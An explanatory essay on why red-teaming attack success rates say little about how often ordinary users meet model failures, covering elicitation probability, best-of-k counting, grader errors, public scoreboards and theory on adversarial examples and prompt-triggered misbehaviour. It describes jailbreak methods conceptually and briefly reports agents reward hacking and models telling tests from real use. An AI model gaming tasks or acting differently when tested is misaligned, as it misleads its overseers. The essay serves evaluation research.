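# What a successful or failed adversarial attack shows about how often ordinary users meet a failure

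## Whether a failure can be reached and how often it happens

Adversarial testing of an AI system is a deliberate search for inputs that make the system fail. AI companies, government institutes and university groups test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, in this way, and they usually publish the percentage of attacks that worked. That percentage doesn't measure everyday risk, because whether anyone can make the system fail is a separate question from how often it fails for the people who use it. A product may rarely misbehave in ordinary use even if most attacks worked, and it isn't necessarily safe if none did.

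The search for failures is usually called red teaming. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes it as deliberately trying to draw harmful outputs from a model, in exercises that end as soon as harmful content appears. People can write the attacks themselves or have a second model write them. According to *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), the purpose is to discover failures "that ordinary usage may not reveal", so red teaming is unlikely to show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

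### Definitions

A failure is an output or action that meets a stated definition of unwanted behaviour. The definition can be broad (any insult) or narrow (usable instructions for making a toxic gas). The grader that applies it may be a person, a rule or another model.

An input, x, is everything the model receives: the user's message, the conversation so far, the operator's standing instructions, and any attached documents. A request that looks like a test is therefore a different x from the request a customer would send. This difference matters because models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report*. The query distribution, D, is the mix of inputs the system receives, and D(x) is x's share of that mix.

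Companies usually run language models with some randomness in word choice, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The elicitation probability of an input x, written p(x), is the chance that one sampled response to x is a failure. The term comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which found many queries with an elicitation probability above zero but below 0.01. Some were attack prompts that looked useless because the model refused them most of the time.

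Prevalence is the share of interactions in real use that end in a failure. It is the average of p(x) over D:

prevalence = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x

If one query in a hundred belongs to a kind on which the model fails 2% of the time, and the model never fails elsewhere, prevalence is 0.01 × 0.02, or one interaction in 5,000. Prevalence depends on D as well as on the model, so it will probably differ between a homework helper and a crisis line that use the same model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the broader point that a measured harm rate also depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling protocol.

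A failure is reachable if some permitted input can produce it within a stated budget of attempts, time or money. The permitted inputs might be only text typed into a public chat window, or they might also include uploaded images. Without a budget, almost any failure would count as reachable, because a language model gives some probability to almost any string of text, so p(x) is seldom exactly zero.

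Two recent papers define their measures in terms of the attacker's budget. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probability of every harmful continuation of a single prompt up to a fixed length, which amounts to p(x) with a cap on length. Its measure of susceptibility to attack is the largest such sum among the prompts an attacker has considered within q queries. In practice the sum can only be approximated, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) studies agents, meaning models that act through software tools. Its budget is a number of attack strategies and a number of conversation turns for each, and it measures the probability that the attacker succeeds before the budget runs out.

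Prevalence is the average of p(x) over D, while reachability depends on the largest p(x) that someone can find, however rarely x appears in D. A failure's prevalence can therefore be tiny even when someone can find an input that almost always causes it.

### Repeated tries

Suppose each try has the same probability p of producing a failure and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one failure in k tries is

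1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently has a probability p of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The bracket is the chance that a single try passes, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k tries pass. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) plots the curve for hypothetical probabilities of 1%, 3% and 5% per try. At 1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% in ten tries and 63% in a hundred. At 5%, it is 40% in ten tries and more than 99% in a hundred.

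Independence is easy to come by when someone samples one unchanged prompt again and again. It is much harder to defend for anything else. Slight variants of a prompt tend to work or not work together, and an attacker who adjusts each attempt in the light of the last has tied the tries to each other, which is why *EvalSafetyGap* offers its curves as illustrations only. When the prompts differ, and the model answers each of them once, Jones and colleagues replace the power with a product:

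1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₖ))

The expected number of failures in n uses is n × prevalence, whether or not the uses are independent. People confuse this with the chance of at least one failure. With a prevalence of one in a million and a million independent uses, the expected number of failures is 1, but there is a 37% chance of none.

### Two imaginary models

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 million queries a day. This is a moderate load, since Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of work by Jones and colleagues, considers billions of queries a day for a deployed model. Model A always fails on one prompt, which makes up a billionth of its traffic, and never fails on any other. Model B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any prompt.

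| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability p(x) | 1 on one prompt, 0 on all others | 0.001 on every prompt |
| Prevalence | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected failures per day | 0.1 (one every ten days) | 100,000 |
| Attacker with the worst prompt, one try | 100% | 0.1% |
| Same attacker, at least one failure in 1,000 tries | 100% | 63% |
| Tester with 10,000 random queries sees at least one failure | 0.001% | 99.995% |

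For ordinary users, B fails a million times as often as A. Someone who sends 20 queries a day would meet about seven of B's failures in a year. Roughly one such user in 137,000 would meet a single failure from A that year.

An attacker would rank the two models in the opposite order. Anyone who finds A's prompt succeeds with it every time. Against B, the same person needs no skill, since any prompt will do, but needs 693 tries for an even chance of success. A test that allowed one try per model, and happened to include A's prompt, would give a success rate of 100% against A and 0.1% against B. That would make A look worse, although customers meet failures more often with B.

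A's failure still happens about 36 times a year. That hardly matters if the failure is a rude joke, but it may be far too often if the failure is competent help with a weapon. The tester with 10,000 random queries would almost certainly have found no failures, which would support calling the failure rare but not impossible.

Both models are artificial, but engineering has similar cases. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, observed that a conventional program that has failed on a particular input will always fail on it until someone removes the fault. Its failures in use still look random because nobody can predict which inputs will come, as in model A. Hardware components can fail in circumstances where they previously worked perfectly, which is closer to model B. Language models mix the two, since p(x) varies a great deal from prompt to prompt and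 is between 0 and 1 on many prompts. Jones and colleagues found something like B in their experiments, where the chance of at least one harmful output over many queries could be high even though no single query had a high elicitation probability.

### Two mistaken inferences

One mistake is to conclude from a successful attack that the failure is common. The attack shows that p(x) is above zero, perhaps well above it, for one x. That x adds D(x) · p(x) to prevalence, and D(x) is still unknown. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) comes close to this mistake when it puts an attack success rate next to "millions of interactions per day" and describes a steady stream of harmful outputs. Multiplying the two numbers makes sense only if the daily interactions resemble the attacks and the success rate is per attempt, which many published rates are not.

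The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed search that the failure cannot happen. A search covers only some inputs, and one harmless response to an input x does not show that p(x) is zero. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a prompt that the model refuses when it always picks the most likely next word, even though the harmful continuations have a total probability of 0.28.

Kaur's argument about inputs outside the search is purely logical. If harm occurred only on inputs that the test almost never draws but users send almost all the time, the test could find no failures while the harm rate in deployment was close to 1. Nobody thinks real systems are that extreme, but the example proves that a clean result on one distribution of inputs doesn't limit the harm rate on another unless some assumption links them.

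Even when an evaluation's inputs match the distribution of real use, it can miss rare failures because it makes far fewer attempts. Anthropic gives the example of an attack technique that looks ineffective over thousands of attempts in an evaluation but works after a million in the real world. By the formula for k tries, if p is one in a million, 5,000 independent tries have a 0.5% chance of producing the failure, and a million tries have a 63% chance. Optimising for failures instead of sampling them does not solve the problem of scale or of mismatched distributions because, as Jones and colleagues note, it can find failures too rare ever to matter and miss others.

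### The same problem in software testing

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) considers a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years, so testers could sample only a negligible fraction and might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ..."

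Taken literally, the remark is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark's ramifications, points out that if a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them proves it correct, and that a passed test proves the absence of bugs for the input tested. The second guarantee doesn't hold for a model that samples its responses, because the model can pass on an input once and fail on it later.

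Dijkstra's arithmetic also showed that the multiplier would perform almost none of its possible multiplications in its working life. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he argued that the rest still mattered, and he called it a "simple-minded point of view" to care only about the few it did perform. Programmers reason about "the product" of two numbers without knowing which numbers will come up, and they can do so only if the circuit would get every product right. So he wanted programmers to argue for correctness from a program's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model, so evaluators still depend heavily on testing.

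John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, built a discipline on the view that Dijkstra had dismissed. Its central idea is the operational profile, which Musa and two co-authors developed in 1987 to make testing as realistic as possible, as Musa (1996) recalled in *The Operational Profile*. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define the profile as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies, which is the same thing as D. Testers choose test cases in proportion to those frequencies, record how long the program runs between failures, and continue until the failure rate is low enough at a chosen level of confidence. They can then claim, for example, that the probability of 1,000 processor hours without a failure, in a stated environment, is at least 0.995. Musa and Ackerman concede that such a claim may not satisfy purists, since the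 software could still fail some day.

Musa and Ackerman also distinguish two jobs of testing. One is checking whether a program works well enough to pass to the next stage, which is a task for measurement. The other is finding the inputs on which it fails so that someone can correct the faults. They consider this outside the domain of measurement, although the profile can help testers decide where to look. The two jobs interfere when testers save time by cutting repetitive cases, because failures then come faster in testing than they will in the field. Musa and Ackerman correct for this by dividing the failure rate seen in testing by a compression factor. The factor is two in their worked example, so they predict half that rate in operation. Red teams have no such factor for converting their results into a failure rate in ordinary use.

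## What an attack success rate measures

When red teams publish a percentage, it is usually an attack success rate, the share of attack goals or attempts counted as successes. To produce one, testers need a list of harmful goals, a method for turning each goal into attempts, settings for the system under test, a grader, and a rule for combining the grader's verdicts into one figure.

### From a list of goals to a percentage

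A goal might be to get help building a phishing website. The method may be to send that request unchanged, reword it, put it in a story, or append text found by an optimisation program. Researchers call a technique a jailbreak if it gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The settings include the operator's standing instructions, the amount of randomness in the model's word choice, and whether a separate filter screens the conversation.

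If the method makes 300 attempts at each of 100 goals, the grader judges 30,000 responses. The testers can report either the share of responses that were failures or the share of goals on which at least one attempt worked. The published figure is normally the share of goals, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, even though the name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks.

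Testers choose the goals of their attacks. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. Some collections were written from scratch, some reused older ones, and some came from people's interactions with models. Practitioners generally write prompts to provoke failures rather than to capture what people naturally do. The interviews also suggested that practitioners tend to overlook the context of use and who the user is. That may be acceptable when looking for weaknesses, but the mix of goals then reflects what the testers were worried about.

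### The quantity behind the percentage

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when two attack success rates can be compared. In their hypothetical example, one jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time on a system and another succeeds 40% of the time. These rates accurately describe the test, but anyone who concludes that the first jailbreak is better is making a claim about goals and attempts outside it, just as researchers use a clinical trial's survival rates to draw conclusions about future patients. Statisticians call the number from the sample an estimate and the unknown quantity it estimates an estimand.

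The success criteria, the goal distribution and the test conditions define the estimand of an attack test, which is the quantity the test is meant to estimate. The success criteria specify which responses count as failures. The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the test's list is supposed to represent. The conditions cover the attacker's method, resources, information and access to the system. The counting rule determines what the testers average.

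Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if their estimands, the quantities they are meant to estimate, are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conceptual coherence. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition. The test must also measure the estimands properly (measurement validity), so the listed prompts must belong to the intended population and the grader must apply the intended criteria.

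Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherent estimands is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The established method spent 500 steps optimising a suffix for each prompt, then drew one response. The new method left the prompt unchanged and drew 8 responses under each of 49 combinations of word-choice settings, 392 in all. A scoring model then picked the response most likely to count as a success. Even if a prompt has only a 1% chance of success per draw, 392 draws have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. The number of draws may therefore explain more of the 89% than the method does. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given the older method 392 chances, by trying 392 of the suffixes it produced during optimisation.

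An attack success rate can be invalid because of the prompts chosen for the test. If many of them don't clearly ask for anything prohibited, a high rate mostly reflects the choice of prompts. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were meant to break AI companies' usage policies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. But one of the prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and judged that complying would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven, and clearly not in two.

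### How the counting rule changes the result

Suppose that a tester has 100 goals, and that each try at goal i succeeds independently with probability pᵢ. The expected one-try rate is the average of the pᵢ. A best-of-k rate counts a goal as a success if any of k tries works, so its expected value is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k. Here are three hypothetical models with the same one-try rate:

| How the 100 goals behave | One try | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 300 |
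|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance per try | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 95% |
| 50 goals have a 2% chance, 50 have none | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| One goal always works, 99 never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The same model can thus have a correctly published rate of 1% or 95%, depending on whether the attacker gets one try or 300 at each goal. Readers can't convert one rate into the other unless they know how the chance of success varies across goals, because a one-try rate of 1% is compatible with any best-of-300 rate from 1% to 95%.

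In a test published in December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 models that anyone can download. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), the models complied on average in about 15% of runs, but complied at least once in five runs on 28.8% of requests. The most compliant model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once on 68.3% of requests. If its chance of complying had been 44.2% for every request, and the five runs had been independent, it would have complied at least once on about 95% of requests. So its chance of complying must have differed widely between requests, and on nearly a third of them it did not comply in any of the five runs.

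Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of the success Huang and colleagues reported came from the settings and how much from repeated draws. They used the same 100 prompts and two sizes of Llama 2, and drew 49 responses to each prompt under each of the 49 settings, or 240,100 responses per model. The one-try rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, where the choice of words is most random, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose.

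The reason is that more randomness spread the chances out. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. In an invented example, one prompt has a 90% chance of success per try and ten others have none. If the first drops to 60% and the other ten rise to 3% each, the average is unchanged, but the expected number of prompts that succeed at least once in 49 tries rises from one to nearly nine. With that many tries, a 60% prompt is almost certain to succeed at least once, and a 3% prompt usually does.

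They also sent Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, without a jailbreak. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues tested on that model reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts per prompt, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The graders differed, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but a sophisticated attack that barely beats repeating the plain prompt probably shows little about the model beyond its randomness.

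Papers also use the same name for different rules. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one of several attacks achieved, while others use it for the success rate of the single attack that did best across all goals. If one attack works only on half of the goals and another only on the other half, the result is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Readers usually can't recalculate the rates themselves, because they would need a log of every attempt.

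### Mistakes by the grader

Everything so far assumed a perfect grader. Suppose instead that the grader catches a share t of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses. A true one-try rate of a then appears, on average, as

t · a + f · (1 − a)

Comparing models is difficult because t and f can differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and a grader is right about 80% of each model's responses, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader catches 76% of the first model's failures and flags 16% of its harmless responses, but catches 90% of the second model's failures and flags 30% of its harmless responses.

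Real graders disagree by more than that. In a 2024 paper on jailbreaks, Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the same attack with a fixed set of rules and with a language model. When graded by the rules, the attack succeeded on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When graded by the language model, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reverses the order. Some disagreements are about the success criteria. In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, for instance, the model ended by refusing but had already used a tool once. Whether that is a failure depends on the definition, and probably on what the tool did.

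Repeated tries make false alarms much worse. If a model never failed but the grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in a thousand, the one-try rate would be 0.1%. After 300 tries per goal, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given goal would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, so about a quarter of the goals would wrongly count as broken. In the mixed case from the table, where half of the goals can't succeed, the same grader would raise the best-of-300 rate from 50% to about 63% but the one-try rate only from 1% to 1.1%.

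These figures assume that the grader's errors are independent. A grader that always misreads one style of refusal would concentrate its errors on fewer goals and inflate the rate less. Missed failures distort the rate less over repeated tries than in a single try, because the attack has more chances to produce a failure that the grader catches. If every goal has a 1% chance per try and the grader misses half of all failures, the one-try rate halves, but the best-of-300 rate drops only from 95% to 78%.

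Best-of-k rates therefore need a second look at the successes more than anything else. This is usually affordable, because someone has to read one flagged response per goal and not all 30,000. (False alarms are also a serious problem when testers sample ordinary use and real failures are rare.)

### Two public scoreboards

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes test results for 78 models. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks and keep the items private so that they stay out of training data. The attacks come from public contests with prizes. For chemical and biological weapons, the score is the chance that a model's safeguards break "within one attempt", where an attempt can be one message or a longer conversation. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1.4% on chemical misuse and 2.9% on biological misuse. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 5.7%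 and 6.2%.

These are one-try rates, so they can at least be compared with each other, but they don't show how a persistent attacker would do. With an average success rate of 1.4% per try, someone who made 50 independent tries at each goal could achieve anywhere from 1.4% to 51% of the goals, depending on how the chance of success varies between goals. The 1.4% applies to people who ask for help with chemical weapons and use jailbreaks devised by people competing for a prize. It would be the same whether one customer in a thousand did that or none did.

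The success rate in one of the contests depends heavily on the denominator. Between 16 and 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models and achieved 157,308 breaks. Gray Swan counts every message as an attempt, which gives a break rate of 2.8%. However, 26% of participants (1,179 people) achieved at least one break, and all 24 models in the ranking were broken at least once. Even the hardest to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed on 0.3% of attempts. Participants were trying to cause failures, and they sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each.

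Gray Swan also measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. The tasks are meant to be ordinary, so the result looks more like a rate of everyday failure. It is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. But Gray Swan's researchers picked the scenarios, and a plain average gives each one the same weight however often users assign such work. It is also easy to mistake the result for a share of scenarios. The news article *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, but the figure refers to runs, since one scenario out of 25 is already 4%.

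Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to its launch article, *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public sets of test prompts with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which the company's industry partners helped to identify. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. These omissions probably include some of the failures that ordinary users are most likely to notice.

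The index is a weighted mean of two rates: the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, which counts for more, and the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers. Including harmless requests stops a model from getting the best score by refusing everything, but it also means that the score alone doesn't show how often harmful requests succeeded. If refusals counted double, for example, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90, and so would a model with 90% on both. The refusal rate also doesn't show how many of the refused requests would have succeeded on a second or tenth try.

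An attack success rate also depends on the test settings. Artificial Analysis wants to simulate "how a motivated actor could engage with each model", so it tests commercial models through their developers' own services and runs downloadable models without safety filters. Omitting the filters is sensible because anyone who downloads a model can do the same. But a customer who uses the same model in a product with filters is using a different system from the one tested.

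*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably, rather than by a percentage.

### The share of users who send such inputs

A one-try attack success rate and prevalence are both averages of p(x), but prevalence weights each input by D(x), its share of real use, while the attack success rate weights it by its share of the test, which depends on the goals and method the testers chose. A best-of-k rate differs from prevalence even more, because it also replaces p(x) with the chance of at least one failure in k tries, and few users send the same request 300 times. Neither rate takes D(x) into account, however well the testers choose the goals, method, settings, grader and counting rule.

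Chouldechova and colleagues note that if the goals were a fair sample of the harmful prompts people send to a deployed system, the attack success rate would show how often that system complies with such prompts in real use. Arena's test comes closer to this, since its requests came from real conversations. But its 15% is a share of dangerous requests, not of all requests. If the 735 requests were the only dangerous ones in the 180,000 conversations, and the models had responded to each once, about 110 conversations would have ended in a failure, or one in 1,600. If Arena had picked its 735 from ten times as many dangerous requests, with the same average compliance, about one conversation in 160 would have ended in a failure, but the attack success rate would still be 15%.

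## Why a successful attack leaves the frequency open

An attack search is a form of optimisation. The attacker tries an input, checks how close the response came to a failure, then changes the input and tries again, keeping the changes that helped. p(x), the probability that input x causes a failure, guides the search. D(x), the probability that a user sends x, hardly matters, because the attacker enters x directly instead of waiting for a customer to send it.

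Suppose an attacker finds a prompt that makes the model fail 90% of the time. If one real query in 10,000 is that prompt, it causes 9 failures in every 100,000 queries. If one in a trillion is, it causes 9 in every 10 trillion. In both cases the attacker would have found the prompt in about the same time and published the same success rate.

The search depends partly on D. Human testers often start from requests that people really make, and some attack programs reject text that doesn't read like ordinary language. Both practices push the search towards more common inputs, but they don't reveal how common those inputs are. A team could correct for the search by recording how much more likely it made each input and weighting the results accordingly, but an attacker who just keeps whatever works has no such record.

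Jones and colleagues define a quantity between the two extremes, "worst-query risk", which is the highest p(x) among n queries drawn at random from some distribution. A rare input affects it only if n is large enough for the input to turn up. An attacker who optimises directly can take an afternoon to find an input that wouldn't turn up in a trillion random draws.

A successful attack may leave even p(x), the probability that the model fails on input x, uncertain. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies failures that come from the randomness of a model's responses to a fixed input. It notes that finding an input that produces a failure doesn't establish how often the model's responses fail. If an attacker sends one prompt repeatedly and it first works on the 200th try, the best guess for p(x) is 0.5%, but anything from about 0.01% to 1.8%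 would fit the result.

### Rare errors close to almost every input

Researchers worked out the clearest mathematical examples in 2018 and 2019, on image classifiers. They wanted to explain why a change that a person barely notices could make a very accurate classifier mislabel almost any image. An image changed in this way is called an adversarial example.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues used an artificial task simple enough to analyse mathematically. A neural network had to tell which of two spheres in 500 dimensions a point was on. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet a search that stayed on the spheres found errors, and the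 average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was only 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair in a sample of 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

So errors were near almost every point, even though they took up less than a ten-millionth of the surface. This can happen because almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. A cap that covers even a tiny share of the surface has to reach nearly to the equator, which puts it close to most other points. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any classifier with an error rate of m on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability m. In 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%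 and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the limit.

A simpler network in the same paper shows how a model can be reliable on average and still have errors that a search can find. Its decisions depended on 500 coefficients, and it would be perfect only if each one was within a known range. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random ones, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. The effects of the wrong coefficients cancel out on a typical point, and a search looks for the unusual points where they add up. With an unlimited supply of training points, the same network learned all 500 coefficients correctly and had no errors left, so such errors aren't inevitable on this task.

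Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, brought the argument closer to real photographs. Take an image made of n numbers and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each. Suppose that the classifier is wrong everywhere beyond a flat boundary at distance d from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The error rate m is the chance that it exceeds d, so

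d = s × (the normal quantile of 1 − m)

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this formula. It does affect the total length of the noise, which is about s√n because all n parts contribute. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with s = 0.1 typically moves it a distance of about 39. The nearest error is far closer:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical distance the noise moves the image |
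|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 39 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 | 39 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.60 | 39 |

An attacker who is allowed to move the image by a distance of 1 would succeed against all three classifiers, even though one of them fails under noise ten million times as often as another.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with several trained classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. Most images came out close to the prediction. In one example, noise that typically moved a photograph of a panda a distance of about 31 caused the classifier to label it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.25 away, and a search found one at 0.19. A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality,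 shows that for a given error rate, no boundary shape can keep the typical noisy image farther from an error than a flat one does.

The formula also works backwards, giving the error rate in Gaussian noise from the distance to the nearest error, if the boundary is flat and the attacker has measured that distance exactly. But an isolated pocket of errors at the same distance would cause almost no errors in noise, and an attack that succeeds within some limit doesn't show which kind of error it found. Images with Gaussian noise also differ from the photographs people upload.

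Ford and colleagues found cases where defences improved one kind of reliability and damaged another. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacks. It resisted small deliberate changes better than an ordinary classifier, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 78%, compared with 97% for the ordinary one. On small photographs, adversarial training helped against noise but reduced accuracy from 86% to 55% under the most severe change of contrast. Users with noisy digits or photographs with badly altered contrast would therefore have met fewer errors with the classifier that was easier to attack.

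Errors can also lie outside the region that real data occupy. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, describe real data as a low-dimensional surface in a space with many more dimensions. A classifier can be right on the surface but wrong just beside it, and an attacker can leave the surface in many directions. Real use would almost never produce inputs off the surface. Attacks can also succeed without leaving the surface, as Gilmer and colleagues' search did in the spheres experiment.

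Later work extended the geometry to other kinds of data. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Shafahi and colleagues proved that even perfect classifiers have adversarial examples if the data are spread out enough within a high-dimensional cube. These theorems are about images or points, where small distances have a clear meaning. Text has no equally natural measure of distance, so the geometry applies to language models only by analogy.

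### Rare behaviours and short prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved something similar for language models. They assume that every sentence has a score for some behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then write the probability that the model gives to any sequence of sentences as a mixture of two components:

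P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone types a prompt. Alignment training can make α very small.

The theorem needs three assumptions. α must be above zero. The bad component must stay bad after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. And the two components must remain distinguishable, which means that each new sentence from P₋ favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, however much text has come before. Then, for any small ε, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

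(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof treats the model as doing something like Bayesian updating. A sentence typical of the bad component is evidence that the text comes from that component, so the model gives the component more weight when continuing the text. Each such sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by roughly e^β, so enough of them will make it dominate from any starting odds above zero.

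The formula contains the logarithm of 1/α, so a much rarer behaviour needs only a slightly longer prompt. Wolf and colleagues' experiments with Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the prompt needs about 2.2 sentences if log 1/α is 18, and 3.4 if it is 30. The second behaviour starts out about 160,000 times rarer but needs only 1.2 more sentences. Picking the best of n responses before showing one to the user adds only (log n)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs, or about half a sentence if n is 100.

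The theorem applies only to models that meet its assumptions, so it doesn't show that any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be prompted. The hypothetical model B, for example, has a non-zero chance of failure, but no prompt can raise it above one in a thousand. The theorem doesn't apply to B because no component of the model stays bad sentence after sentence.

The assumptions are also hard to check in real models, because nobody can extract the two components from a language model. Wolf and colleagues instead used a model they had trained to misbehave as a stand-in for P₋. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model turned towards the bad behaviour after about three sentences from the stand-in, roughly the number predicted. That supports the mechanism for the behaviours they tried, though the trained stand-in may be easier to tell apart from the good component than whatever is actually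 inside a model.

The weight α describes the model before any prompt and does not account for what users ask, so it is not prevalence. But the theorem gives a reason why successful prompting reveals little about how rare a behaviour was before the prompt. Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before alignment training. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour both rarer and easier to trigger. If so, ordinary users could become safer while attackers needed shorter prompts.

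### Measurements in which the two came apart

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research (2022) measured both how hard one system's failures were to find and how often they ordinarily occurred. The system added one sentence to a short story, and a classifier was supposed to block any sentence in which a character was injured. A failure was any such sentence that the classifier let through. Contractors searched for failures, the researchers trained the classifier on them, and the contractors then attacked the new version.

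Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure. The average rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that suggested word changes, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. In a random sample of 100,033 story snippets, 2,447 contained an injury. The classifier missed two of them before adversarial training and two after it. Someone who saw only the search times might have concluded that failures had become half as common.

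Two misses are too few to support a strong conclusion. They are compatible with a true average of about 0.2 to 7 misses per test, so the experiment couldn't have detected a halving. It does clearly show that failures were rare among random snippets but quick to find deliberately. The original classifier let through about one injurious snippet in every 50,000 random ones, while a contractor with the tool found a failure in 13 minutes. Contractors could also write the continuation as well as the start of the story, so they could submit sentences that the story generator would almost never have produced.

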